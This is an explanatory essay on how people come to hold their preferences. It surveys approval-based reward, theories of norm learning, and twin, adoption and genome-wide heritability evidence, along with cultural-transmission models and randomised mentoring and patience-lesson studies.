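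In 2025 Byrnes described one such reaction, which he called "Approval Reward". When people we like or admire seem pleased with us, our brains give us a reward, and when they seem displeased, we get a penalty. Imagining their response comes to have a similar but weaker effect. Byrnes suspects that many people give themselves these small rewards thousands of times a day without noticing.

A simple formula illustrates the idea:

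reward = s + a × v

Here s is how an action feels in itself, v is how another person feels about it, and a is how much that person matters. Suppose the girl from the previous section would rather buy sweets than put her coin in a jar, so s is −1 for saving. Her father is pleased when she saves, so v is 2. If a is 0.8, because she admires him, saving brings a total reward of 0.6 and she will tend to do it again. If a is 0.3, the total is −0.4 and she will probably buy sweets. If she sees him as an enemy, a is negative and his approval makes saving even less attractive.

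This could help to explain the weight w from the previous section, which measures how far the girl adopts her father's preference. On Byrnes's account, w would depend largely on whom she admires. He observes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds but ignore those of 40-year-olds, or even make a show of breaking them.

Approval might also sustain preferences about the distant future. An 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in 15 years has never experienced being one. Byrnes thinks such a student signs up for a chemistry class because she already enjoys the approval, real or imagined, of people who admire doctors. If everyone she looked up to admired monks and nuns instead, the same drive for approval might lead her to want to become a nun, so the drive does not determine which future she wants.

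Byrnes thinks approval even affects which desires people regard as truly theirs. He imagines someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If this person's friends admire walkers, he will want to walk more and complain that he is addicted to his book. If they admire readers, he will blame restlessness for his walks. Both activities feel the same to him in either case, but his preferences about his own preferences are reversed.

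Some of this rests on established neuroscience. The hypothalamus contains one group of cells that is active when an animal is hungry and another when it is full, and each inhibits the other. Byrnes proposes, by analogy, that two groups of cells register whether someone is a friend or an enemy. He acknowledges that nobody has identified these cells. The larger circuit that he thinks produces both compassion and Approval Reward is also hypothetical, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* presents its whole solution as a hypothesis. In the earlier *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes said he did not intend his examples as complete and accurate descriptions.

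His claims about careers and self-image are even more speculative, because they rest mainly on everyday observation. One reader fairly objected that if Approval Reward can explain why someone saves up for a car, it can be stretched to explain nearly anything. A useful test would check whether people who care unusually little about approval find it harder to stick to long plans that bring no other reward along the way.

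There is better evidence that people find it rewarding when others agree with them. In experiments Heyes describes, adults judged the attractiveness of faces or pieces of music and then learned whether others agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. The experiments don't establish that this response is innate, and Heyes uses them to argue that people learn norms by the same general processes they use to learn about food or money.

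### Did people evolve to learn norms?

Many of the preferences that children take from their culture come with norms, such as the expectation that a decent person will marry or have children. Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich define norms as "learned behavioral standards shared and enforced by a community". Heyes counts Chudek and Henrich among the "norm psychologists", who hold that people inherit mental abilities specialised for learning and following norms, but do not claim that the norms themselves are innate. In their view, these abilities evolved because our ancestors lived under norms. People who quickly grasped what their group required would have avoided punishment and left more children.

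The most detailed version comes from the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who proposed two innate mechanisms in 2006. The first lets people recognise signs of a norm, work out what it requires and store it. The second makes them want to follow the stored norms and punish anyone who breaks them. On their account, a girl who hears her aunts pity a childless neighbour would infer that women ought to have children and begin to want to follow that norm for its own sake.

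Norm psychologists support this view by pointing out that norms are universal and important, that children follow them early, and that adults follow them even when they have nothing to gain, as when they tip in restaurants they will never return to. Heyes replies that reading and writing are important too, but are too recent for people to have evolved special mechanisms for them. Children may also learn a lot about norms from adults who are not trying to teach. For instance, when parents talk about a picture book, they mention fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help.

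Heyes explains the tipping with ordinary reward learning, the same process that might lead the girl with the coin jar to enjoy saving for its own sake. In Heyes's example, a Victorian child first stands up for adults to earn a smile and later stands even when nobody smiles. A wish to have children could presumably outlast the praise that first encouraged it.

Heyes also presents evidence that seems hard to reconcile with a specialised mechanism: people confuse what is common with what is right. In a survey of 30 European countries, adults who thought questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, was more common also tended to find it more justifiable. In another study, adults learned about a fictional hunting tool, and their idea of its normal length combined the lengths they had seen most often with the lengths they had been told were best for hunting. She argues that a mechanism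 dedicated to detecting what people ought to do should be less easily influenced by information about what they usually do.

A norm psychologist could answer that copying common behaviour was a useful shortcut for our ancestors. Heyes considers that answer an evasion unless somebody specifies when the shortcut was useful and shows that people today mistake common behaviour for proper behaviour in matching conditions. Whoever is right, this mistake matters for preferences about the future. If high rents lead most couples in a town to stop at two children, their neighbours may come to believe that two is the proper number, and could keep believing it after rents fall.

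Punishment is another point of dispute. In laboratory games, people pay to punish players who have cheated someone else, even when everyone is anonymous. Norm psychologists take this as evidence of an innate motive to enforce norms. But Heyes cites experiments in more natural settings, where people in Western countries seldom punish on others' behalf when they think no one is watching. Participants in the games may have wanted to impress the experimenter.

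Heyes's own theory has two parts. Young children learn to comply with norms through general processes that many animals share, helped by small genetic changes that make humans more attentive to faces and voices and more sensitive to social rewards. Later they learn to think explicitly about what people ought to do. She calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a specialised mental skill that people learn from others, like literacy. In support, she cites experiments with older children and a study of people aged 5 to 86 in which scores for moral reasoning rose with years of formal education. The study shows only a correlation, and people who reason well may stay in school longer.

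The main objection to Heyes's theory is that any gadget so useful should have become innate by now. Genes that made it easier to learn would have spread until people needed little learning. Heyes answers with research on fear. Snakes attract people's attention more readily than flowers do, but once people have learned to fear either one, the fear fades at the same rate. Evolution seems to have changed what people notice but not how they learn, which is close to what Turner would expect. This is only indirect evidence about norms, because obligations, unlike snakes, can't be seen.

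Heyes presents her theory as a framework for further research and proposes ways to test it. For example, experimenters could reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning produces norms, the children should then start to protest when somebody copies the adult. If an innate mechanism does, the rewards should make little difference.

Neither side thinks that genes specify a wish for six children. They would disagree about how children develop when they hear very little talk of right and wrong. If Chudek and Henrich are right, those children should still quickly pick up whatever norms their companions enforce. If Heyes is right, they might grow up less able to think about what anyone ought to do, and have less of that ability to pass on to their own children.

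## How much of the difference between people is genetic?

If all humans inherit a talent for picking up norms, it cannot explain why one woman wants six children and her sister wants none, but genes that differ between the sisters might. Researchers usually estimate the influence of such genes by comparing identical and fraternal twins.

### The twin method

Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up with each other, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, the obvious explanation is their greater genetic similarity.

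The standard model splits the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1. A is the share that goes with genes. C is the share that goes with the shared environment, meaning whatever makes siblings in one home alike apart from their genes. E is everything left over. Identical twins have all of A and C in common, while fraternal twins have half of A and all of C. If rMZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins, then

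rMZ = A + C

rDZ = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A, and the rest follows:

heritability = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

shared environment = 2rDZ − rMZ

remainder = 1 − rMZ

Suppose researchers ask twins how many children they want, and the answers correlate at 0.40 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.30, meaning that 30 percent of the variation in people's answers is associated with genetic differences. The shared environment accounts for another 10 percent, which leaves 60 percent for everything else. This does not mean that genes account for 30 percent of the number any one person wants.

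The remainder covers whatever makes identical twins differ, such as an illness or different friends, as well as measurement error, such as careless answers. This error makes both genes and upbringing look less important than they are. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, cite an estimate that about 40 percent of the variation in experimental measures of risk preference is noise. If the invented survey were equally noisy, only 0.60 of the variation would reflect real differences between people. Dividing by 0.60 raises heritability from 0.30 to 0.50 and the shared environment from 0.10 to about 0.17.

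### How the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. If teachers and relatives treat identical twins more alike, and this influences what the twins want, the formulas count the resulting similarity as genetic. They also assume that parents do not choose each other for the trait. When religious people marry each other, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the formulas attribute some of the genetic resemblance to upbringing.

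The model also depends on the effects of genes simply adding up and on a sample large enough to give reliable correlations. *Heritability of attitude toward economic risk* reports correlations of 0.57 for 158 identical pairs and 0.02 for 62 fraternal pairs. The simple formulas turn these into a heritability of 1.10 and a shared environment of −0.53, both impossible. With so few fraternal pairs, their true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.34 to 0.39. Combinations of genes that only identical twins have in common could also produce this pattern. Researchers now usually prevent impossible estimates by fitting models that keep every share between 0 and 1, but this doesn't improve the data.

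Twins can also influence each other. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) studied the earnings of 44,500 pairs of American twins. Their records did not show which twins were identical, so they compared same-sex with opposite-sex pairs and used ordinary siblings to correct for differences in how families treat boys and girls. Some firms pay more than others for similar workers, and the estimated heritability of this pay premium was 0.21. But 11.4 percent of same-sex twin pairs worked for the same firm, twice the rate among other same-sex siblings. When the economists excluded pairs who shared an employer, the estimate fell to 0.07, not distinguishable from zero. The estimated heritability of overall earnings fell only from 0.36 to 0.31.

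Twins who follow each other into a firm might also follow each other into a church or a political party. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations for why twins have similar ideologies and found little support for them, so genes probably do influence political views. But twins could still influence each other enough to inflate estimates of the genetic effect.

### Risk, giving and patience

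Most estimates of genetic influence on economic preferences are moderate. *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues, 2009) attributes about 20 percent of the variation in both giving and risk taking to genes, based on how twins behaved in experiments. *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* (Shikishima, Hiraishi and colleagues, 2015) reports how 1,199 adult twins in Japan responded to a classic pair of gambles on which many people choose inconsistently. Genes accounted for about a third of the variation, and unshared experience and measurement error accounted for the rest.

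A Swedish pension reform in 2000 required almost every adult to choose investment funds at the same time, which allowed researchers to test genetic influence outside the laboratory. In *Genetic variation in financial decision-making*, Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2010) matched these choices to the Swedish Twin Registry and estimated that genetic differences explained about 25 percent of the variation in portfolios. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Is Financial Risk-taking Behavior Genetically Transmitted?*, used data on almost 30,000 twins.

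Kettlewell and colleagues pooled the earlier experiments on risk and also found that genes explained 25 percent of the variation, with a confidence interval from 20 to 30 percent. They then ran their own experiment with adult Australian twins and estimated how often people chose by mistake. After they removed this noise, genes explained 36 to 48 percent of the variation in risk aversion, and the shared environment explained 8 to 15 percent.

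The results for patience are more puzzling. The earlier studies together suggest a heritability of 38 percent, with an interval of 16 to 59 percent. In their preferred analysis, Kettlewell and colleagues found no genetic influence and attributed 33 percent of the variation to the shared home environment. But when they did not adjust for risk aversion, they found a genetic influence instead of one from the home.

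A choice between $100 today and $110 in a month shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose two women both discount a month's delay by 6 percent. For the first, value rises in proportion to money, so the later payment is worth 110/1.06, or about 103.8, and she waits. For the second, value rises with the square root of money, which also makes her averse to risk. The later payment is worth √110/1.06, or about 9.89, to her, and the earlier one is worth √100, or 10, so she takes the $100. She looks less patient than the first woman, although they discount the delay equally. If genes affect risk aversion, a study that ignores risk aversion will find that impatience is heritable.

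This explanation is convincing as far as it goes, but one experiment should not overturn the earlier ones, especially as Kettlewell and colleagues found that their estimates depended heavily on the choice of model. Estimates for trust depend just as much on the measure. *Heritability across different domains of trust* (Kettlewell and Tymula, 2024) used four measures on 1,120 twins and obtained heritabilities from 1 to 37 percent. Results vary even within a single game. The review *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* reports that when twins decided how far to trust a partner with money, heritability was 10 percent in the United States and 20 percent in Sweden, although the Swedish interval runs from 3 to 38 percent.

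### Political attitudes and age

No one in these experiments ranked possible futures. Political and religious attitudes are closer to preferences about the future, since they concern the kind of society people want. A 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 twin studies found an average heritability of 0.49 across all the traits studied. Card and colleagues note that its 35 studies of social values averaged only 0.31.

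The genetic share of differences in political attitudes depends on age. According to *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), family and other shared surroundings have an important influence in adolescence. As that influence diminishes in adulthood, the genetic share increases.

Byrnes has suggested why genes matter more as people get older, even though older people have had longer to learn. Suppose a girl's temperament would draw her to authoritarian politics, but she grows up without ever hearing an argument for it. At 14 she has no such views. By 30 she has lived in several places, met many people and read a great deal, and she has kept the arguments that appealed to her. An identical twin who shared her temperament would probably find the same arguments appealing. The twin method counts their agreement as genetic, even though both twins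 learned their views.

### Evidence from adoption

Adopted children get their genes from one set of parents and their upbringing from another, so adoption separates influences that are mixed together in ordinary families. If agencies do not place children with families similar to their biological ones, a resemblance to the biological parents must come from genes or conditions before birth, and a resemblance to the adoptive parents must come from upbringing.

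*On the Origins of Risk-Taking* (Black, Devereux and colleagues, 2015) found that Swedish parents who invest in the stock market raise their children's participation by about 34 percent, and that factors before and after birth both contribute. Among people with some financial wealth, however, there was only a very weak link between adoptees and their biological parents. The published version, *On the Origins of Risk-Taking in Financial Markets* (2017), concludes that upbringing has the stronger influence on what fraction of their money people put into stocks and how much their portfolios fluctuate.

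This is hard to reconcile with the Swedish pension results, but the studies measured different things. The pension reform made everyone choose, whereas buying shares is voluntary and takes some knowledge. A mother can teach her son how to open a brokerage account without making him more willing to take risks. Twin studies also capture the effects of combinations of genes that a parent cannot pass on intact.

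Adoption studies also suggest that the influence of the home on political attitudes can last. Marginal Revolution's *Your political views are not your own* (2021) quotes a study of 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes studied, both parents had influenced their children through genes and in other ways. Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of the parental environment were largest for political orientation and egalitarianism.

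### Evidence from DNA

Researchers can also look for the specific genes involved. Early studies each tested a single promising gene, often with poor results. *No Association between Oxytocin Receptor (OXTR) Gene Polymorphisms and Experimentally Elicited Social Preferences* tested nine variants of one gene in 684 Swedish twins who played games for real money. It found no significant link between the variants and the twins' behaviour, and it failed to replicate an earlier finding linking the gene to how much people give away.

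Genome-wide studies instead test hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants, one at a time, for a link to a trait. Because so many tests would produce many links by chance, researchers set a very strict standard for significance and need enormous samples. Karlsson Linnér and colleagues did this for risk tolerance in 2019, in a study that Kettlewell and colleagues summarise. More than 900,000 people answered yes or no when asked if they would describe themselves as willing to take risks, and their answers were associated with 99 places in the genome. Even so, the heritability estimate was only 5 percent, or 16 percent for a combined measure of risky behaviours.

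Geneticists call the gap between such figures and those from twin studies "missing heritability". Part of it may arise because studies measure a trait with a single crude question. Genome-wide studies also miss rare variants. For height and body mass index, sequencing the whole genome largely closes the gap, which suggests that twin studies were roughly right about those traits. But twins can influence each other's social outcomes in ways they cannot influence each other's height. Card and colleagues suspect that this influence inflated the twin estimates for social outcomes, so some of the missing heritability never existed.

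Genome-wide studies can also overestimate genetic influence. Suppose that people from one region want large families because of their religion, and that some DNA variants happen to be common there. Those variants will be associated with wanting children even though they don't affect that desire. Comparing full siblings avoids this error. Chance determines which half of each parent's genes a child receives, so siblings differ genetically without differing in region, religion or ancestry.

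### What heritability cannot show

If everyone in the invented survey had wanted between three and eight children, and a generation later everyone wanted two fewer, the people who wanted more than their neighbours would still want more by the same margin. Both twin correlations would therefore be the same, and heritability would still be 0.30. The average number of children wanted would have fallen by two, but the twin study would not show why.

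Twins in the same country also share its language, laws, schools and television. These may influence their preferences deeply, but they do not count as "shared environment" in a twin study, which covers only what differs between homes.

A trait's heritability can also change over time. Suppose that in the survey, genetic differences contribute 3 units of variation and everything else contributes 7, so heritability is 3/10, or 0.30. If schools and incomes then become more equal, and the non-genetic variation shrinks to 3 units, heritability rises to 3/6, or 0.50, even though people's genes haven't changed.

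A high heritability estimate therefore doesn't mean that a preference is hard to change. Kettlewell and colleagues conclude from their twin study that patience is more malleable than risk aversion. They may be right, but the study reflects only the environments those twins experienced. A kind of schooling that none of them had could change risk aversion more than patience.

### Do heritable values refute theories of learning?

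Geoffrey Miller thinks that findings like these refute theories in which people learn nearly all their values. Arguing against Turner and Pope's shard theory in 2022, he wrote that every reliably measurable trait that varies between people is somewhat heritable, including religious, political and moral values, and that growing up in the same home often makes little difference. As he reads the theory, genes set up a few crude rewards before birth and learning then takes over. Heritability should therefore fall as people grow up, but he says it often rises.

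His evidence about age is mixed. The increase in heritability is clearest for intelligence, from about 20 percent in infancy to 80 percent in adulthood according to one review, but intelligence is not a value. For personality, a meta-analysis he cites found that heritability decreases slightly with age. The results on political attitudes fit his argument, but Byrnes's story about the girl and her reading shows that a theory of learning can also predict that heritability rises with age.

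Turner replied that a trait can be heritable without its content being in the genes, as in the earlier case of placid children drawn to large families. His own example was mathematical skill, which is heritable even though evolution could not have selected people for algebra, since our distant ancestors did none. Genes might, for instance, improve learning in the parts of the brain that people later use for mathematics. Playing basketball is probably heritable too, largely because height is.

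Miller answered that genes can build a preference without containing a description of it, just as they build a spine or a retina through a process of development that nobody fully understands. He argued that they could build a fear of death in the same way, and that our inability to imagine how is not evidence against it. Turner accepted that evolution could produce people who tend to care more about their own group. He denied only that genes can specify a circuit that responds exclusively to the thought of death. Both men therefore expect values to be heritable, and one of shard theory's developers guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in values. More twin studies of the usual kind will therefore not settle the dispute between Miller and Turner.

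Miller's evidence counts against any theory in which everyone starts with the same rewards and only experience makes people different. Turner saw no reason why shard theory should imply this, since innate rewards can vary between people and over a lifetime.

The twin results are harder to reconcile with Russell's conjecture that children infer what their parents want and adopt it. Twins raised together observe the same parents, so if copying parents explained most of the differences between people, fraternal twins would be almost as alike as identical twins, and the shared environment would explain much of the variation. In the Australian experiment, it explains at most 8 to 15 percent of the variation in risk aversion. Patience and the political attitudes of adolescents fit his conjecture better. Russell also includes peers, and twins with different friends would learn different things from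 them, which would count towards the remainder. If every family in a country wanted six children, all its children could learn that wish at home, yet a twin study would find no effect of the home because the homes would not differ in this respect.

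## How do people take on the preferences of those around them?

Twin studies are consistent with people learning a lot from each other, but they don't show how this happens. A girl in a town where most couples have six children might later have six herself because her husband's family insists on it, which would change only her behaviour. She might come to believe that parents of six are less lonely in old age. Or she might come to rank a life with six children above other lives. Only the last of these would change her preferences, but studies often measure behaviour or beliefs instead.

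### Watching what people give up

Russell's conjecture that children infer and then adopt their parents' preferences requires children to be good at inferring them. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger and his colleagues have proposed that people do this with a "naive utility calculus". Even young children, on this account, expect others to choose whatever brings the most reward after subtracting its cost. If R is reward and C is cost, someone who picks x over y reveals that

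R(x) − R(y) > C(x) − C(y)

A choice that takes effort or sacrifice reveals more about a person's preferences than an easy one. If a grandmother prays at the shrine next door, her granddaughter learns little about how much she values it. If she passes that shrine and walks two hours to another, she must value the distant shrine enough more to justify the extra walk. A granddaughter who doesn't know that her grandmother's knees hurt will still underestimate how much the distant shrine matters to her.

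This calculation changes what the girl believes about her grandmother, but not what she wants for herself.

Listening to what people say they prefer can be a poor substitute for watching what they do. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that people usually mention only their first choice, not their full ranking. They show how this could push a learner towards extremes. Suppose half of a young woman's relatives think six children is best, followed by four and then two, while the other half rank them in the opposite order. She hears "six" and "two" but never "four", although nobody ranks four last. If she had known the full rankings, she might have settled on four as a compromise.

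### Tastes as compressed experience

Imitation changes behaviour directly. A boy can copy the way his uncle kneels without knowing what kneeling is for, and a preference for kneeling may follow later or not at all. Leibo and his co-authors propose how such a preference could develop, as part of a theory in which other people cause most of an individual's tastes.

In one model, a person has something like a large language model in the brain, a network that predicts what comes next from what came before. Someone facing a choice behaves as if answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The answers come from memory. A man who remembers many happy hours of 16th-century Mongolian folk music, and few of electronic dance music, concludes that he is the kind of person who prefers folk music. He may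 then decide to devote his life to studying it, or come to believe that his people's folk culture is worth fighting to preserve. That belief is a preference about the collective future, and in this model it could begin with the music his family happened to play at home.

Leibo and colleagues describe tastes as the result of aggregating, compressing and generalising a person's experience. In their example of compression, others often encourage a person to eat vegetables. At first she has to remind herself that she is a vegetarian. Eventually her experience of thousands of meals is compressed into a simple disposition, and she prefers vegetables without thinking about it, even when meat is on sale.

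This theory also implies that people may not have one consistent ranking of futures. In an example about holidays, a person's concern for health favours the beach over the mountains, a taste for adventure favours the mountains over a foreign city, and intellectual interests favour the city over the beach. Each comparison triggers a different influence, so the preferences form a cycle. If rankings of whole lives work like this, a person's answer to Russell's two-films test could depend on which pair of films they watch.

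Leibo and his co-authors offer their account as an alternative to theories in which people maximise a numerical reward. They grant that both kinds of theory are general enough to fit all the facts, which makes theirs difficult to test, but they argue that theirs is simpler. It also isn't clear that their account avoids relying on reward, because the folk music fan has to remember the music as enjoyable, and something must have made it enjoyable. The theory allows for non-social influences, such as the pain of touching a hot coal, but gives individual trial and error a small role. It offers little explanation of why identical twins end up more alike than fraternal twins, although it could probably accommodate inherited differences in temperament.

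### Approval and conformity

Parents and neighbours teach by example, but also by smiling, scolding and gossiping. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that such reactions spread norms early in human history, even before complex language. Learning from other people's reactions is safer than learning from consequences. A child whose mother shouts when he reaches for a poisonous mushroom can learn to avoid it without eating it. Learning from reactions is also faster. A farmer whose crop fails may not know whether to blame the seed, the soil, the weather or his technique, but an experienced neighbour can frown at his technique while he is still planting.

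*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that social reinforcement passes on norms only if the two people's interests are at least partly aligned. A father has no reason to teach his son to farm badly, but a rival might. The paper's account of how norms could have spread isn't based on an experiment. It also treats a norm as a regularity in behaviour, so people could follow one without coming to want what it requires. An innate drive such as Byrnes's Approval Reward might explain how they come to want it.

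People can conform without any approval. They may copy a majority because they think it knows something, which changes their beliefs, or because they don't want to stand out, which changes their behaviour. Living as the majority does could then change their preferences too. Leibo and his co-authors quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they take part in a monogamous way of life, and mostly not the other way round.

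In a 2020 study of eight societies, Bailey House and colleagues examined when children begin to follow local norms. What people in a society judged to be right predicted how adults there behaved when sharing meant giving something up. Children's responsiveness to new norms developed similarly in all eight societies. In middle childhood, roughly the primary-school years, their sharing also began to follow their own society's pattern. The researchers take this as evidence of a universal psychology for norms. Heyes could reply that children everywhere have had several years of praise and correction by that age. Either way, the experiments measured behaviour, and a child may share because she wants the other child to have something or because she knows what adults expect.

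### Why parents teach, and how minorities last

Deliberate teaching can change a person's beliefs, behaviour or preferences. A father who explains compound interest to his daughter changes her beliefs, and if he makes her save a coin each week, he changes her behaviour. Many parents also want their children to value thrift.

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) ask what happens to a society when parents try to pass on their own preferences. They assume parents love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own tastes, and they call this "imperfect empathy". A devout mother may know that her son would be happy as an unbeliever and still think he would be worse off. She can influence him by spending time with him, or by choosing a religious school or neighbourhood.

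In the model, every child starts without a preference and has one parent, who is either type A or type B. Let q be the share of adults who are type A. A type-A parent passes the trait on directly with probability dA. If that fails, the child copies a random adult, who is type A with probability q. The child of a type-A parent therefore becomes type A with probability

dA + (1 − dA)q

A child of a type-B parent becomes type A only if the parent fails and the random adult is type A, which has probability (1 − dB)q. Weighting these two probabilities by the shares of parents gives the type-A share in the next generation:

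q' = q[dA + (1 − dA)q] + (1 − q)(1 − dB)q

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

q' = q + q(1 − q)(dA − dB)

Suppose that 30 percent of adults are devout and the rest are not. Devout parents succeed directly 40 percent of the time and the others 20 percent of the time. Then

q' = 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.342

The devout share rises to 34.2 percent in one generation, although both kinds of family have the same number of children. If the two probabilities never changed, the devout would eventually make up almost the whole population.

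But parents' efforts should change as the population does. A devout mother in a devout town can leave much of the work to teachers and neighbours, because her son will probably copy a believer anyway. If she is surrounded by unbelievers, the same effort makes more difference. In a simple version of the model, effort d costs the parent ½d², and devout parents value having a devout child by an amount VA. Their effort raises the chance of success only in the 1 − q of cases where the child would otherwise have copied an unbeliever, so their best choice is

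dA = (1 − q)VA

By the same reasoning, the other parents choose dB = qVB. To match the example, VA must be about 0.57 and VB about 0.67. The two efforts are equal when q is about 0.46, so the devout share would rise from 30 percent and level off near 46 percent. Both groups would then succeed directly about 31 percent of the time. If the devout share started at 80 percent, it would fall towards the same level.

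A minority can persist because its parents try harder to pass on their traits. The smaller the minority, the more its parents stand to gain from that effort, while parents in the majority try less. Bisin and Verdier show that a mixed population results whenever families put less effort into passing on a trait as it becomes more common, and none once everyone has it.

A minority won't necessarily last. In the case called "It takes a village to raise a child", parents can pass a trait on directly only if another adult whom the child meets happens to share it. Parents in a small minority then gain little from their efforts. If both groups value success equally, at 1, and the devout are again 30 percent of the population, the direct success rate is only about 6 percent for devout parents, against 15 percent for the majority. The devout share falls until the trait disappears. If the devout had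 started above half, the other trait would have disappeared instead. Whether a minority survives may therefore depend on whether its children need to find their parents' values confirmed outside the home.

Some of this effort is also wasted, because only the difference between dA and dB affects q'. Rates of 0.2 and 0 would give the same 34.2 percent as 0.4 and 0.2. Both groups of parents could lower their rates by the same amount without changing the outcome, but neither has a reason to do so alone.

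The model leaves out genes, and real children don't choose whom to copy at random. Bisin and Verdier write in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* that the resilience of ethnic and religious traits across generations motivates much of the research on cultural transmission. That resilience fits the model, but it is hardly an independent test, because economists built the model to explain it.

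### Do children resemble their parents because of upbringing?

Parents and children have similar preferences. In 2012 Thomas Dohmen and colleagues reported that Germans' willingness to take risks and to trust others resembled their parents'. These attitudes were also related to those common in the area where people lived, as we would expect if children copy adults outside the family.

Genes could produce much of the resemblance between parents and children. In the simple twin model, a parent and child share half of the genetic influences on a trait, so genes alone would produce a correlation equal to half the trait's heritability. If the heritability of risk aversion is 40 percent, which is within the range that Kettlewell and colleagues found, the correlation would be 0.20 even if parents taught their children nothing.

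A German study of generosity and trust has the same problem. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2018, published in a journal in 2020), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues measured "prosociality", which covers how much people share, trust others and help in everyday life. When one mother scored a standard deviation higher than another, her child scored about 0.26 standard deviations higher on average. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) If prosociality were 20 percent heritable, as Cesarini and colleagues estimated for giving, genes alone would predict about 0.10. But a third of each child's score came from the mother's description of the child, and a mother who thinks well of people may describe both herself and her child kindly. Researchers have to change part of a child's upbringing to find out what effect it has.

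### A year with a mentor

Kosse and colleagues studied a German programme called Baloo and You, in which volunteers, mostly university students, spend time with primary-school children. They wrote to families in Bonn and Cologne with children aged seven to nine, and found 590 that were eligible because they had a low income, less educated parents or a single parent. A lottery selected 212 of these families for the programme, and the other 378 served as a control group. The study also included 122 better-off families for comparison.

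Each mentor usually met a child for one afternoon a week, to cook, visit a zoo or just talk. The meetings added up to about 92 hours on average and cost about 1,000 euros per child. Afterwards the children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and a child they didn't know. They also said how much they trusted other people, and their mothers rated how considerate and helpful they were. The interviewers didn't know which children had been in the programme.

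Children in the selected group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average child from the middle of the control group to about its 61st percentile. The gain was enough to close the gap between poorer and better-off children, which had been 0.23 standard deviations. Of the selected children, 74 percent got a mentor. If selection made no difference to the rest, the effect on those who got one was about 0.27/0.74, or 0.36 standard deviations.

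The children shared more and trusted more, but the improvement in their mothers' ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. Trust is largely a belief about what other people are like, so part of the overall effect is a change in belief. The extra sharing could reflect a stronger wish that other children have toys, or a clearer idea of what a nice child does.

The difference between the groups remained two years after the programme ended. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of programme evaluations, classes this later effect as small. By then, according to CrimeSolutions' *Baloo and You*, the researchers had lost touch with 30 percent of the children in both the mentored and control groups, but the losses weren't related to the children's initial scores.

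Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the effect to contact with a very prosocial adult and another 20 percent to more intense interaction, such as conversations and games. This fits the idea that children learn from people they admire. However, the lottery determined only which children the programme would take. It did not separately vary how generous the mentors were or how much they talked, so the percentages depend on statistical assumptions.

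A later study of the same children looked at the choice of secondary school, which is closer to a preference about the future. In Germany children move into different types of secondary school, and the academic track is the usual route to university. *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions* (Falk, Kosse and Pinger, 2025) found that disadvantaged children were 20 percent more likely to enter that track if the lottery had assigned them a student mentor, who spent afternoons with them for a year. The mentoring may have made university seem desirable, or convinced families that it was possible. It affected parents as well as children, so we can't tell from the choice of school whose preferences changed, if anyone's did.

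Mentoring's effects on preferences don't always last. EconPol's *Mentoring Improves the School-to-work Transition of Disadvantaged Adolescents* describes a German programme for teenagers that raised patience, school achievement and interest in work. Three years after it began, more of the disadvantaged participants had started an apprenticeship, but the gain in patience had not lasted.

### Lessons in patience

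Mentors influence children by example and attention. In *Fostering Patience in the Classroom*, Alan and Ertac (2017) tested whether teachers in Istanbul could make children more patient through ordinary lessons. Of 37 schools, they randomly assigned 15 to start the lessons in spring 2013, 10 to start that autumn, and 12 to serve as a control group. Teachers of nine- and ten-year-olds agreed to spend at least two hours a week on the material for eight weeks.

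In one lesson, a girl named Zeynep wants to save for a bicycle but sees other things she wants to buy now. Her time machine takes her to one future in which she has saved and another in which she hasn't. The class discusses how she would feel in each, then builds a time machine of its own. The lessons avoided teaching children that waiting is always right. In a story about twin sisters, one could choose not to wait and have no regrets.

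To measure patience, the researchers offered children two gifts today or a larger number in a week. In later rounds, the children divided five tokens between an earlier and a later date, and tokens saved for the later date earned interest. Children who had taken the lessons needed less interest to wait and moved more gifts to the later date. They still did so when their choices were anonymous, which makes it less likely that they were trying to please their teachers. A year after the lessons, they were also about 10 percentage points less likely to get a low behaviour grade at school.

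Alan and Ertac followed up the first group after 34 months and the second after 27, and reached about 63 percent of all the children. The effect on patience persisted for girls, better students and children whose choices at the start had been consistent over time.

The lessons clearly changed behaviour, but Alan and Ertac don't claim that the lessons changed the underlying preference for sooner or later rewards. Children might have started to wait because they wanted to see themselves as patient people. Or a child who pictures both of Zeynep's futures clearly may discover that she had always preferred the one with the bicycle. Zeynep's two trips resemble Russell's two films of a life, on a smaller scale, and in his terms this discovery would be preference update rather than preference change.

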